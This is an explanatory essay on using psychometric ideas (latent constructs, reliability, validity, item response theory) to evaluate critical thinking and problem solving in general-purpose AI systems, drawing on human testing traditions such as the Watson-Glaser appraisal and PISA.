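# Critical thinking and problem solving as targets for evaluating general-purpose AI

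## Measuring an ability that cannot be observed

General-purpose AI systems, chiefly large language models, take on almost any task a user can describe. Most evaluators test them with collections of questions that have known answers. Some researchers propose measuring broad abilities instead, including critical thinking (roughly, judging whether claims and arguments hold up) and problem solving (reaching a goal when no routine leads there). Testers cannot observe these abilities directly, so they have to infer them from a system's behaviour, as psychologists have done with human abilities for over a century.

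Unlike a chess program, a chatbot has to respond to whatever its users type. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note that ChatGPT can write a mathematical proof in the style of a Shakespeare play on request, and that nobody could test every such task in advance. Longer lists of tasks do not solve this problem. BIG-Bench has over 200 tasks, including some on biology and medicine, yet Wang and colleagues judge it insufficient for evaluating a general medical assistant because the situations that might arise are too varied. An average score describes how the system did on the listed tasks, and any claim about how it will handle the next request, which may not be on any list, needs further argument.

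### Performance and ability

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchmark" to mean a dataset paired with a scoring metric. Each question or problem in the dataset is an item. A system's performance is its score on a set of items under particular conditions (the prompt, settings and tools). Ability, which many evaluators call capability, is a property of the system itself and should hold across different sets of items.

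People usually consult benchmark scores to learn about ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, remarks that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can price insurance or teach children, and that they care little about any particular mathematics benchmark. But scores can change while ability stays the same. A system trained on the test questions can score well from memory. Wrong answer keys also distort scores, and so can a change as small as new names in an arithmetic problem.

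Jo and Wilson (2025) conclude in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a benchmark result never measures capability directly. Evaluators have to infer capability from the result, and the inference depends on a theory of what being capable at the task means, which they mostly leave unstated. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that many published charts labelled "capability" show only average performance by benchmark or subject. It argues that a number represents a capability only if the evaluation accounts for what the items demand or how difficult they are. This condition is reasonable, because a score of 90 per cent on easy items does not show how the system would do on hard ones.

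Propensity, meaning what a system tends to do, is also separate from ability. A model that can answer a chemistry question may still refuse to, which lowers its score even though the model is no worse at chemistry.

### Constructs and indicators

Psychologists call a property such as critical thinking a latent construct because they infer it from a range of behaviours rather than observing it directly. An indicator is an observable result, such as the answer to one test item, that they take as evidence about the construct. The classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A construct comes with general statements that people who have the attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y with a certain probability.

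They wanted constructs for a reason close to the AI evaluator's. They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That coefficient is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. But a counsellor has to forecast behaviour in situations for which nobody has worked out a correlation, and so must rely on a general idea, in this case anxiety. Once the scores are interpreted as anxiety, more evidence is needed, because the test might really measure academic ambition. In the example, scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

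### Constructs that cause scores and constructs that summarise them

Temperature is a "reflective" construct, meaning that it causes its indicators, which are thermometer readings. Heating a room raises the reading on every thermometer in it, but warming one thermometer's bulb by hand doesn't heat the room. Socioeconomic status is a "formative" construct, meaning that it is made up of its indicators, which are education, income, occupation and neighbourhood. A person who finishes college therefore gains status even if their job, pay and address stay the same. Stenner, Burdick and Stone (2008) use both examples in *Formative and Reflective Models*. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Gruijters and Fleuren (2017) compare reflective indicators to smoke, from which an observer estimates the size of a fire, and formative indicators to the fire's fuel.

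One way to tell a reflective measure from a formative one is to remove some of its components. A reading test that loses two or three items still measures reading, but an index of socioeconomic status that loses income measures something different. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, accepts this check but warns against basing it on correlations alone, because items can also correlate when they share wording or a test method.

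Confusing the two affects predictions. Antonoplis (2022) points out in *Studying Socioeconomic Status* that in 2016 Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump and reported less stress, while those with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton and reported more stress. "Higher status" is therefore associated with either result, depending on whether the researcher used income or education to measure it.

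Critical thinking may be a single underlying ability that causes success at spotting fallacies, weighing evidence and noticing unstated assumptions. If so, a high score on some of these tasks is a reason to expect success on the others, including tasks nobody has written yet. But "critical thinking" may instead be only a name for the sum of several separate skills. The score then summarises that mixture, and it supports a forecast about a new task only to the extent that the task requires the same mixture.

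Statistics on test scores will not settle which of these is true. Gruijters and Fleuren point out that good statistical fit is necessary but not sufficient for believing in an underlying cause. Stenner and colleagues cite a 1979 analysis of nine facts about each of 490 people on parole, such as whether they had a high school diploma or planned to live with their family. The data fitted a latent trait model fairly well overall, though with some instability, and the researchers took the result to show a trait, the ability to complete parole. But a diploma is plainly not a symptom of that ability. Intervention provides stronger evidence. If training the supposed ability changes every indicator, including those the training did not target, a common cause becomes much more plausible.

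### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across repetitions, items, wordings or raters. The oldest formal treatment, classical test theory, takes an observed score to be a true score plus an error:

observed score = true score + error

The error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true score. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores. It runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.8 means a fifth of the variation is error. Testers estimate it by giving the test twice, comparing one set of items with another, or having two raters mark the same answers. Kearns separates errors caused by features of an item, such as confusing phrasing, from errors caused by circumstances, such as a participant's tiredness. With enough items, both tend to cancel out.

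Errors cancel out less dependably when AI systems are tested. Jo and Wilson argue that phrasing, sampling settings and surrounding context shift a model's answers systematically, whereas the classical theory allows only for random error. Benchmarks typically phrase each question only one way, so running the same prompt a hundred times does not remove error caused by the wording. Wang and colleagues mention that reversing the order of questions in a personality questionnaire, which people would hardly notice, can substantially change a language model's responses. Prompts also affect estimates of how difficult the questions are. According to *Measured or Real?* (2026), difficulty estimates from a single prompt configuration have a reliability of at most 0.65, so at least a third of their variation is noise.

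### Validity

A measurement can be consistent and still wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high. Validity concerns whether a score means what its users take it to mean, and Cronbach and Meehl distinguished several kinds. Content validity requires the items to be a fair sample of some defined universe, as a spelling test might sample a dictionary. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts something outside the test, such as later results at work. When the tester collects the outside measure at the same time as the score, this is called concurrent validity. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct. It becomes unavoidable when, as with critical thinking, nobody accepts any single outside measure or universe of items as an adequate definition of the quality being tested.

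Much of the evidence for construct validity consists of correlations. A test of critical thinking should correlate with tests of argumentation, since both require judging whether reasons support a conclusion (convergent validity). It should correlate less with tests of spatial reasoning, such as recognising a rotated shape (discriminant validity). Correlations of 0.7 with argumentation and 0.3 with spatial reasoning, for example, would be consistent with the test measuring critical thinking. If both were 0.7, the test might be measuring something that all three tests share, and the correlations would not justify interpreting its score as a measure of critical thinking in particular.

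AI benchmarks have this problem too. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings on reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with those on other reasoning benchmarks. They also examined BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One of its items says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question cannot be answered. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Accuracy rankings on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

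Low correlations are harder to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl observe that when two tests meant to measure the same construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in how researchers have formulated the construct.

Theorists also differ over what validity requires. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who holds that a real attribute must cause the scores, with Messick and Kane, who ask whether the inferences people draw from a score are warranted. Cronbach and Meehl's answer was a "nomological network", a theory of how the construct relates to other constructs and to observable behaviour. The three views are largely compatible. For a claim about unforeseen tasks, the immediate question is whether the inference is warranted, but answering it takes a theory. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*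 (2025) requires a theory that sets out the construct and its relations to other constructs, and test data covering the attributes that the theory links to the construct.

### Correcting for measurement error

Noise in two tests lowers the correlation between them, so two tests can look more distinct than the abilities behind them are. The psychologist Charles Spearman devised a correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

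corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If a critical thinking test and a problem-solving test correlate at 0.72 and each has a reliability of 0.8, dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities corrects for measurement error and gives 0.72 / √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.9. The corrected correlation suggests that the tests measure very nearly the same thing, although the uncorrected one might be taken to mean that they measure related but separate abilities. With reliabilities of only 0.5, the same underlying correlation of 0.9 would produce an observed correlation of 0.45.

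The correction is easy to compute, but it is also easy to trust too much. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. *Measured or Real?* reports the same problem in machine learning. For two scores that researchers compute on training images, the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 of 100 image categories. The problem comes from the division, because an estimated reliability near zero can make the result arbitrarily large. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. AI benchmarks often violate that assumption. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Shared errors raise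 the observed correlation, and the correction then inflates it further.

### Item response theory

A plain average treats every item alike. Item response theory instead models the chance of a correct answer from the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the item. Its two-parameter version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the probability of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale, whose zero is a matter of convention. When they are equal, P is one half.

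For a system with θ = 1 and items with a = 1, an item of difficulty 0 gives P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), about 0.73. An item of difficulty 2 gives 1 / (1 + exp(1)), about 0.27. With the same ability, the system would therefore score about 73 per cent on a benchmark of the easier items and 27 per cent on a benchmark of the harder ones. Raising a to 2 widens the gap between the two probabilities, to about 0.88 and 0.12.

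Conversely, two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if their errors fall on items that discriminate differently, as Jo and Wilson point out. A correct answer raises the estimate more on an item that sharply separates strong systems from weak ones than on an item that both get right almost equally often.

Unlike an average, the formula can give a system's probability of success on an item it has never tried. This requires that the new item depend on the same ability θ as the old ones, which is a question of construct validity, and that its a and b be known. Evaluators normally estimate a and b from many other systems' answers to the same item. For a task that nobody has set before, there are no such answers, so the difficulty has to come from another source, such as a judgement of what the task demands.

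## The argument for testing abilities instead of tasks

In 2023 Wang and colleagues proposed construct-oriented evaluation. Testers would measure a small number of underlying abilities and use the results to predict performance, instead of collecting scores on ever more tasks. These predictions could cover a task that nobody has set before, provided someone can say which abilities it requires.

### From human abilities to AI abilities

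Behavioural scientists commonly assume that relatively few constructs can explain a wide range of behaviour. Wang and colleagues' proposal extends this assumption to the outputs of AI systems. In support, they quote the psychologist Thurstone, who wrote that "to deny this faith is to affirm the primary chaos of nature". But AI abilities may not cluster as human ones do. Almost anyone who can solve a differential equation can also compare two decimals. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), an article about a workshop on AI testing, notes that an AI system able to solve a complex differential equation might still rank 2.11 above 2.9. Such unevenness suggests that describing AI systems may take more constructs than describing people, or different ones, though it does not refute the assumption.

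Wang and colleagues then point to psychology's record of prediction. Researchers have predicted students' grades from cognitive ability, self-esteem, hope and attributional style (how people habitually explain events). Personality measures predict health, job satisfaction and criminal activity. This record is better evidence that the scores are useful than that they measure the traits they are named after. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test construct validity the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

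The conclusion that constructs should also predict how AI performs on unforeseen tasks rests on an analogy with people. Wang and colleagues warn against taking the analogy too far. For example, quick thinking often accompanies high ability in people, but small language models typically run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. Wang and colleagues want to borrow psychology's method of finding and checking constructs, and they expect the constructs themselves to differ. Results from human testing show that the method can work, but evidence from AI systems is needed to establish whether it works for AI.

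They also do not recommend ability tests for every purpose. To find out whether an algorithm can drive a car safely, they would test its driving. A test of spatial reasoning is more useful for predicting performance on several tasks that depend on that ability, such as navigating a new environment and drawing blueprints for an engine.

### Identify, measure, validate

The method has three stages. In the first, testers identify constructs, either from theory or from data. Experts working from theory might adapt a human construct such as emotional intelligence, keeping the recognition of other people's emotions and dropping awareness of one's own. Researchers working from data collect many scores and use factor analysis to explain the correlations among them by a few unobserved variables. Psychologists identified the "Big Five" personality traits this way.

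Naming such a pattern is risky. Cronbach and Meehl imagine an investigator who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities all correlate, and concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then a test of arranging blocks, with instructions given in mime, is found to depend heavily on the same factor, and the investigator has to revise that conclusion. An evaluator who labels a factor "critical thinking" runs the same risk, because the label leads people to expect certain results on tests that no system has yet taken.

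To measure the construct, testers then write items that require it and as little else as possible. A number series to complete is abstract enough to exclude many irrelevant influences, while a simulated consultation is closer to real use. Wang and colleagues favour scoring with item response theory, partly because it can place systems that answered different items on one scale. Testers could then replace items that have leaked into training data and still compare new systems with old ones.

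In the validation stage, testers check that the scores are consistent and that they predict something of interest. For instance, if GPT-4 beats GPT-3 on problem-solving tests, testers could check whether scientists who use GPT-4 for research are more satisfied than those who use GPT-3. Without such checks, the first two stages produce only a plausible list of abilities and a set of scores.

### The medical assistant

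Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a system that excels at communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving. Without testing it on specific tasks, they write, "we can confidently predict its performance as a general medical assistant", even in forms of medical practice that do not exist yet.

This claim is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with their own third stage. Testers cannot validate the three scores as predictors of medical performance without observing performance on some medical tasks. A more defensible claim is that scores that have predicted results on many varied medical tasks give grounds for forecasting the result on another.

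The argument for testing abilities requires those abilities to be stable. A system that reasons well about a tidy written medical case has to reason about as well when a patient rambles or changes the story halfway through. The psychologist John Rust (2026), in *When Intelligence Left the Test*, doubts that testers can assume this. He points out that classical testing assumes an ability "is there first" and that the test samples it, whereas an AI system adapts during a dialogue. His objection applies most strongly to a single score from one set of conditions. Testers could respond by measuring how much a system's results change as a conversation develops.

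The list of abilities also has to be complete. Wang and colleagues offer their three only as examples, but these leave out medical knowledge, and a doctor also needs to recognise what must never be done. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a follow-up on medical AI with many of the same authors, report that GPT-4 passed the Japanese medical licensing examinations, but that language models sometimes chose answers a doctor must avoid. Wang and colleagues concede that newly identified AI constructs are likely to be partial or biased, which makes it hard to justify confidence about unfamiliar tasks, where a missing ability is most likely to matter.

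Finally, strength in one ability must not hide weakness in another. Suppose a medical case goes well only if the system gets the relevant facts from the patient, reaches the right diagnosis and plans suitable treatment, and its chances of success at these steps are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5. The average is 0.8, but if the steps are independent, the chance of handling the whole case correctly is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.45. A profile of abilities therefore needs a rule for combining them, and the rule may differ from task to task. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes a method that estimates several abilities of a system together from its pattern of successes and failures and the demands of each task. The method reveals very different ability levels in systems with similar overall performance.

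Sun and colleagues state the prediction more carefully than the 2023 paper does. They say that constructs allow forecasts for any task that requires the same constructs or a subset of them. Someone must still work out which constructs a new task requires. A later study, with two co-authors who also worked on the 2023 paper, addresses this problem and predicts success on tasks that a model has never encountered, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*.

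They also propose using such forecasts to decide which outputs doctors review. Output would be rejected where the system will probably fail and accepted where it will clearly succeed, so doctors would review only the borderline cases. The forecasts would have to be very reliable, because if a forecast of success is wrong, a harmful answer can reach the patient without any doctor having seen it.

### What makes a claim about an ability true

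Cronbach and Meehl hold that saying what something is means setting out the laws in which it occurs, which together form what they call a nomological network. For critical thinking, the network might include the claims that training in argument analysis improves it and that people with more of it find more errors in a flawed study.

A sparse network leaves the construct vague and allows two people to read the same evidence in opposite ways. One psychologist may take aggressiveness to mean openly assaulting others, while another also includes repressed hostility. The same result could then convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it does not. Evaluators of AI could disagree in the same way about whether a system is good at critical thinking if it spots a user's false premise when asked but never mentions it otherwise. The answer depends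 on whether the construct includes a propensity to object.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set a simpler condition: the attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other tests can be evidence of validity, but they do not constitute it. Suppose some systems score higher than others on a problem-solving test only because they memorised more of the answers, and that they also memorised the answers to related tests. Scores on the tests would correlate well even though the first test was not measuring problem solving.

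Their condition is demanding, and an earlier paper by the same three shows that a well-fitting statistical model does little to meet it. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) consider John, whose level of intelligence is associated with a 0.70 probability of answering a certain item correctly. This may mean that John himself would succeed on 70 per cent of independent attempts, or that 70 per cent of people at his level always get the item right and the other 30 per cent always get it wrong. Data in which each person answers once fit both readings. To tell them apart, a tester would have to give John the item repeatedly and erase his memory between attempts. The standard model therefore describes differences between people but provides almost no information about what goes on inside any one of them.

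Likewise, finding a factor across many AI models doesn't show that any one of them has a corresponding ability. Some models may score higher on all tests because their developers used more computing power or better data, for example, even if no single "reasoning" mechanism operates in each model. But testers can do something with AI that they can't with people: give a model the same item a thousand times, starting from the same state each time, and so observe directly whether it succeeds on 70 per cent of attempts.

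### What it is for a model to have a capability

Machine learning researchers often define capability by behaviour alone. According to *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model M has a capability if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

where m is a measure of success, q a query, p a prompt, E the average over queries and prompts, and τ a baseline. The average must be significantly above the baseline and must survive small changes of wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly treats capability as "a regularity in model behavior" across groups of similar test samples. Definitions like these are easy to apply and make no claim about hidden causes. They support forecasts about similar queries, and leave open how far "similar" extends.

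In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) think reliable success is not enough to show an ability. They imagine Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict might be luck, so he has to succeed reliably. If he fails in bad light, he has not lost the ability. But if he succeeds only because he has memorised the labels of these particular vases, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition, his success is a coincidence and does not show that he can detect forgeries.

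Roughly, they propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". A model counts as trying to do X if being directed at X is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that it has intentions. One test is to alter the input. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should change its answer when 23 becomes 24, and should keep it when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to answer 57 whatever the question will give the right sum, but it will still answer 57 when the numbers change. In a real case, the language model BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as treating sentences with many words in common as related. It did worse on examples built to defeat the shortcuts.

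To apply the analysis, evaluators run many queries under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts. They discard outputs where the model was not trying to do the task, then check whether it reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. Refusals therefore do not count against the model's ability. But if a model refuses 900 of 1,000 questions and correctly answers 95 of the other 100, the evidence covers only a narrow range of questions, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution here.

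The analysis explains why a failure need not show inability, but it is less useful for forecasting performance. A single favourable set of conditions is enough for a model to have an ability, and users may never find those conditions. Harding and Sharadin therefore allow for abilities specific to a deployment, which evaluators assess using the queries and settings of that deployment. A model that has memorised every question it will ever face can have such an ability, but this gives no reason to expect success on a new question.

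### Circularity and independent prediction

Critics can object that explanations by ability are circular: a system solves problems because it has problem-solving ability, and the evidence for the ability is that it solves problems. If test scores were the only evidence, they would be right, since "ability" would be another name for the score.

To show that a test measures an underlying ability, researchers can use its scores to predict behaviour outside the test. Cronbach and Meehl hold that many successful predictions about outwardly different behaviours support a construct more strongly than a few predictions, or many about similar behaviours, because a rival explanation is unlikely to fit them all. They cite a personality scale developed with patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters. Professional actors also scored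 high, as psychologists familiar with the scale would have predicted. No simple description of behaviour covers both groups, which makes it more plausible that the scale measures an underlying trait.

Another of their examples resembles the problem of unforeseen tasks. A questionnaire about vocational interests gives a separate score for each occupation. Men with high engineering scores in college mostly had engineering careers 19 years later. This gives only slight reason to trust the other scores, because interest in engineering may settle earlier in life than interest in art. But if researchers followed up thirty of the scores and all predicted careers as the theory said they would, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first. Similarly, an AI's success on thirty kinds of task supports a forecast about another kind if the thirty are diverse and a theory connects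 them. Success on thirty multiple-choice tests of school subjects would give much less support for such a forecast.

Predictions must also be able to fail. When one does, researchers may revise the theory, but Cronbach and Meehl then require new data to test the revision. Without that rule, an evaluator could explain away any failure on a new task by saying that the task needed another ability.

*Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) reports a small experiment of roughly the right kind. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, and the versions were about equally accurate on reviews like those in their training data. Scores on tests of eight narrower abilities were still a strong signal of how accurate each version would be on other kinds of text, so the ability tests provided information that ordinary accuracy did not.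 However, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each new kind of text, using the versions' accuracy on that text, and no such results exist for an unforeseen task. All 100 versions also did the same job, whereas the system in the medical example may be given any job.

### One model, many roles

Psychologists use different statistics for repeated measurements of one person and single measurements of many people. This distinction is less clear for AI. Wang and colleagues ask whether a model told to answer as a cautious nurse and then as a confident surgeon counts as one person or two. They also ask whether a model remains the same person after further training, and whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 belong to one population.

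Wang and colleagues suggest that testers could treat a model as one person if its results under different settings vary little, and as a population if they vary enough. One person's scores on a repeated test vary little, and mostly because of passing influences such as mood, while scores across a population vary a lot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "enough" needs a definition, and suggest using the variances seen in humans as a guide.

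The amount of variance in a model's answers is a poor criterion on its own for deciding whether the model counts as one person or many, partly because evaluators control it. The same model shows almost no variance when they ask for its most probable answer each time, and a great deal when they assign it a hundred eccentric characters. The result could also differ by construct, so that a model counts as one person in arithmetic and as many in a personality test. Two different models may also score almost identically without being one person.

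Reliability also depends on whether each model or each combination of model and prompt counts as one person. Suppose that differences between models contribute 60 units of variance to a set of scores and differences between prompts contribute 40. If each model is one person, the variation across prompts is error, and reliability is 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.6. If each combination is a separate person, the same 40 units count as real differences, and reliability could be close to 1. Testers therefore have to decide what they are measuring before they can say how much of the variance is error.

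Harding and Sharadin offer a better starting point, which is to count whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model and whatever evaluators vary as part of the conditions. Someone comparing underlying models would treat the prompt as a condition, while a hospital that buys a chatbot with fixed instructions can treat those instructions as part of the system. Wang and colleagues also mention multilevel modelling, which separately estimates how much variance comes from the model, the assigned character and the wording of the prompt. This makes a single verdict about persons and populations unnecessary for many purposes.

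Some evidence suggests that models differ from one another consistently. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a study that made six leading models divide a fixed budget across 12 dimensions of behaviour. Each model's profile was stable and distinct. This supports treating a model as one person when measuring its tendencies, though it is not evidence that the model's abilities are stable.

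### Sampling the tasks instead

An evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties by making no claim about hidden abilities. On this view, testers should define the tasks that matter, draw a fair sample of them and report how often the system succeeds. The psychologist Anne Anastasi took a similar position in 1950. Cronbach and Meehl quote her as writing that it is "pure speculation" to claim a test measures anything beyond its criterion, the outcome it is used to predict.

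Testing a system on tasks has a statistical advantage. If a system succeeds on 80 per cent of 400 tasks drawn at random from a hospital's records, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, so its success rate on all the tasks in those records is probably between 76 and 84 per cent. This calculation doesn't depend on a theory of clinical reasoning or on how many abilities the system has. Advocates of ability testing accept much of this. The ADeLe Team, which promotes rating test items by the abilities they demand, calls average scores useful for assessing performance on a specific task when the test conditions match the conditions of use.

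Medical licensing also relies partly on sampling. Sun and colleagues present the British procedure as a model for AI. It combines a multiple-choice test of applied knowledge with an assessment in which candidates respond to scenarios that might occur in practice. Examiners can interpret responses to the scenarios as signs of underlying skills, but the scenarios are also samples of a doctor's work. Sun and colleagues also want to keep benchmarks, and present psychometric methods as a way to interpret and improve them.

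Testing a sample of tasks gives no guarantee about tasks outside the set that the testers defined. New tasks appear as diseases and treatments change and users find new things to ask. The evaluator can draw a new sample as use changes, which works when the changes are gradual and early mistakes do little harm. Otherwise the evaluator has to argue that the new tasks resemble the old ones in the respects that matter. Cronbach and Meehl note that anyone who goes beyond listing a group of tests and describes what they have in common is already guessing how further tests will behave. An evaluator who says that a new task "needs the same kind of reasoning" as the sampled ones is making a claim about an ability, and needs the same evidence as anyone else who makes such a claim.

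If a hospital uses a system only to summarise discharge letters, testing it on a sample of those letters is simpler and safer than testing its abilities. The developer of a general assistant, however, has no complete list of tasks to sample from. The developer can sample past requests to estimate how the assistant handles ordinary use, but predicting how it will handle a new kind of request requires some view of its abilities.

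## Human tests of critical thinking and problem solving, and their use on AI

Educators and psychologists tested critical thinking and problem solving in people long before anyone wanted to test them in AI, and AI evaluators can borrow their definitions and test items. But experts disagree about how far these abilities transfer beyond the subjects in which people learned them. An item that measures reasoning in a student may also measure something else in a language model.

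### What critical thinking includes

In 1962 the philosopher Robert Ennis defined critical thinking as "the correct assessing of statements". eCampusOntario's *What Critical Thinking Is* calls this too narrow, partly because it leaves out dispositions and habits of mind. Ennis's later and better-known definition is reasonable, reflective thinking focused on deciding what to believe or do. He also listed the dispositions of an ideal critical thinker. The first on his 2002 list, reproduced in Kansas State University's *Defining Critical Thinking*, is to care that one's beliefs are true and one's decisions justified.

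In 1987 a committee of the American Philosophical Association asked Peter Facione to find out where the experts stood. Facione ran a Delphi study, in which panellists answer successive rounds of written questions and see each other's arguments without the names. Facione (1990), in *Critical Thinking*, reports that the 46 panellists, about half of them from philosophy departments, agreed on six core skills:

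- interpretation, or working out what a statement, graph or event means
- analysis, or identifying the claims and reasons in an argument
- evaluation, or judging how credible the claims are and how well the reasons support them
- inference, or drawing conclusions from the evidence
- explanation, or stating and justifying one's reasoning
- self-regulation, or checking and correcting one's own thinking.

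More than 95 per cent of the panel considered analysis, evaluation and inference central, and 87 per cent said the same of the other three. One assessment expert objected that interpretation belongs to communication, and that analysis overlaps with reading. Another pointed out that self-regulation means applying the other skills to one's own thinking, which makes it extremely hard to test on paper. Both objections also apply to testing AI. A model that misreads a passage can fail an item even if it reasons well from that misreading, and a final answer does not show whether the model checked its work.

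The panel's agreement settles how experts use the term, but it is not evidence that one underlying ability produces all six skills, and the panel did not claim it was. The experts described an ideal that perhaps nobody fully meets, and chose not to look for necessary and sufficient conditions.

They also distinguished skills from dispositions such as open-mindedness, inquisitiveness and willingness to reconsider. They thought someone who has the skills but fails to use them appropriately is "most unlikely" to count as a good critical thinker. The Center for Assessment (2021) gives the example of a person who can judge whether information is true but doesn't bother to. Facione's *The Disposition Toward Critical Thinking* discusses the hypothesis that skill and motivation go together, in which case teaching the skills would make people both able and willing to think. An AI evaluator makes a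 similar assumption by expecting a model to mention a study's weaknesses unprompted because it can list them on request.

A more recent definition is easier to turn into a test. *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues, 2025) adopts the view of Pasquinelli and colleagues that critical thinking means assessing the quality of available information and adjusting one's confidence accordingly before acting on it. Testers can measure whether someone's confidence is well adjusted. If someone is 80 per cent confident in each of 50 claims, about 40 should turn out to be true.

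### How tests of critical thinking work

The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, which employers and universities have used for decades, has five parts: drawing inferences, recognising assumptions, deduction, interpretation and evaluating arguments. In the inference part, test-takers read a short passage, accept it as true, and rate each proposed inference as true, probably true, probably false or false, or answer that there is insufficient data. An invented item in this style might read:

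*A town library stayed open two hours later every evening in March. It lent 20 per cent more books in March than in February. Proposed inference: the longer opening hours caused the whole increase.*

"True" is plainly wrong. March has 31 days and February usually has 28, so we would expect about 11 per cent more lending in March even if nothing else had changed. That is a good reason to choose "probably false", but a test-taker who uses only the passage might choose "insufficient data" because the passage gives no daily figures. Real test makers try to remove such ambiguity, but the score still depends partly on knowing how much outside knowledge the test allows. A language model may have learned that convention from published practice materials.

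Multiple-choice tests are quick to score and can be statistically sound, but Peczuh and colleagues report concerns that they reveal little about how people handle real problems. The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment therefore includes open questions, and the Ennis-Weir test asks for a written reply to the arguments in a fictional letter. Open answers need markers, who may disagree. When Peczuh and colleagues had graduate students rate school essays on six subskills, they accepted an agreement of 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, although researchers typically require 0.8. They also had to omit information seeking, because a finished essay does not show how its writer looked for information. An evaluator who reads only a model's final answers can't assess information seeking either.

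### Problem solving, from fixed puzzles to changing situations

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the classic account of problem solving in *Human Problem Solving* (1972). In their account, a problem has a starting state, a goal state and a set of permitted moves, called operators. The states these moves can reach make up the problem space, and solving the problem means searching that space for a path to the goal.

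In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Each disc can be on any of three pegs, so three discs give 3³ = 27 states, and the shortest solution takes 2³ − 1 = 7 moves. With ten discs there are 59,049 states and the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves. People can't search so many states one by one, so they use rules of thumb such as means-ends analysis, in which they find the most important difference between the current state and the goal and choose a move that would reduce it. If something blocks that move, removing the obstacle becomes a new subgoal. To move the largest disc, for example, the player must first clear the smaller ones off it.

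The puzzle states everything the solver needs to know, which real problems seldom do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, and its *Student problem solving skills* describes problem solving as understanding and resolving situations "where a method of solution is not immediately obvious". The definition includes willingness to engage with such situations, so it combines an ability with a disposition, as the Delphi panel's account of critical thinking does. PISA tested individual problem solving in 2012 with questions that required students to interact with objects on a screen, according to THE Journal's *American Students Ahead of the Curve on PISA Problem Solving Scores* (2014). For example, a student might have to work out what an unlabelled control on an air conditioner does by moving it and watching the temperature. If the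 question described every control, it would test reading and planning instead.

PISA 2015 tested collaborative problem solving. Students worked with computer-simulated partners and had to find out what the partners knew, agree on who would do what, and notice when the plan was going wrong. The simulated partners gave every student comparable teammates but made the conversation less natural.

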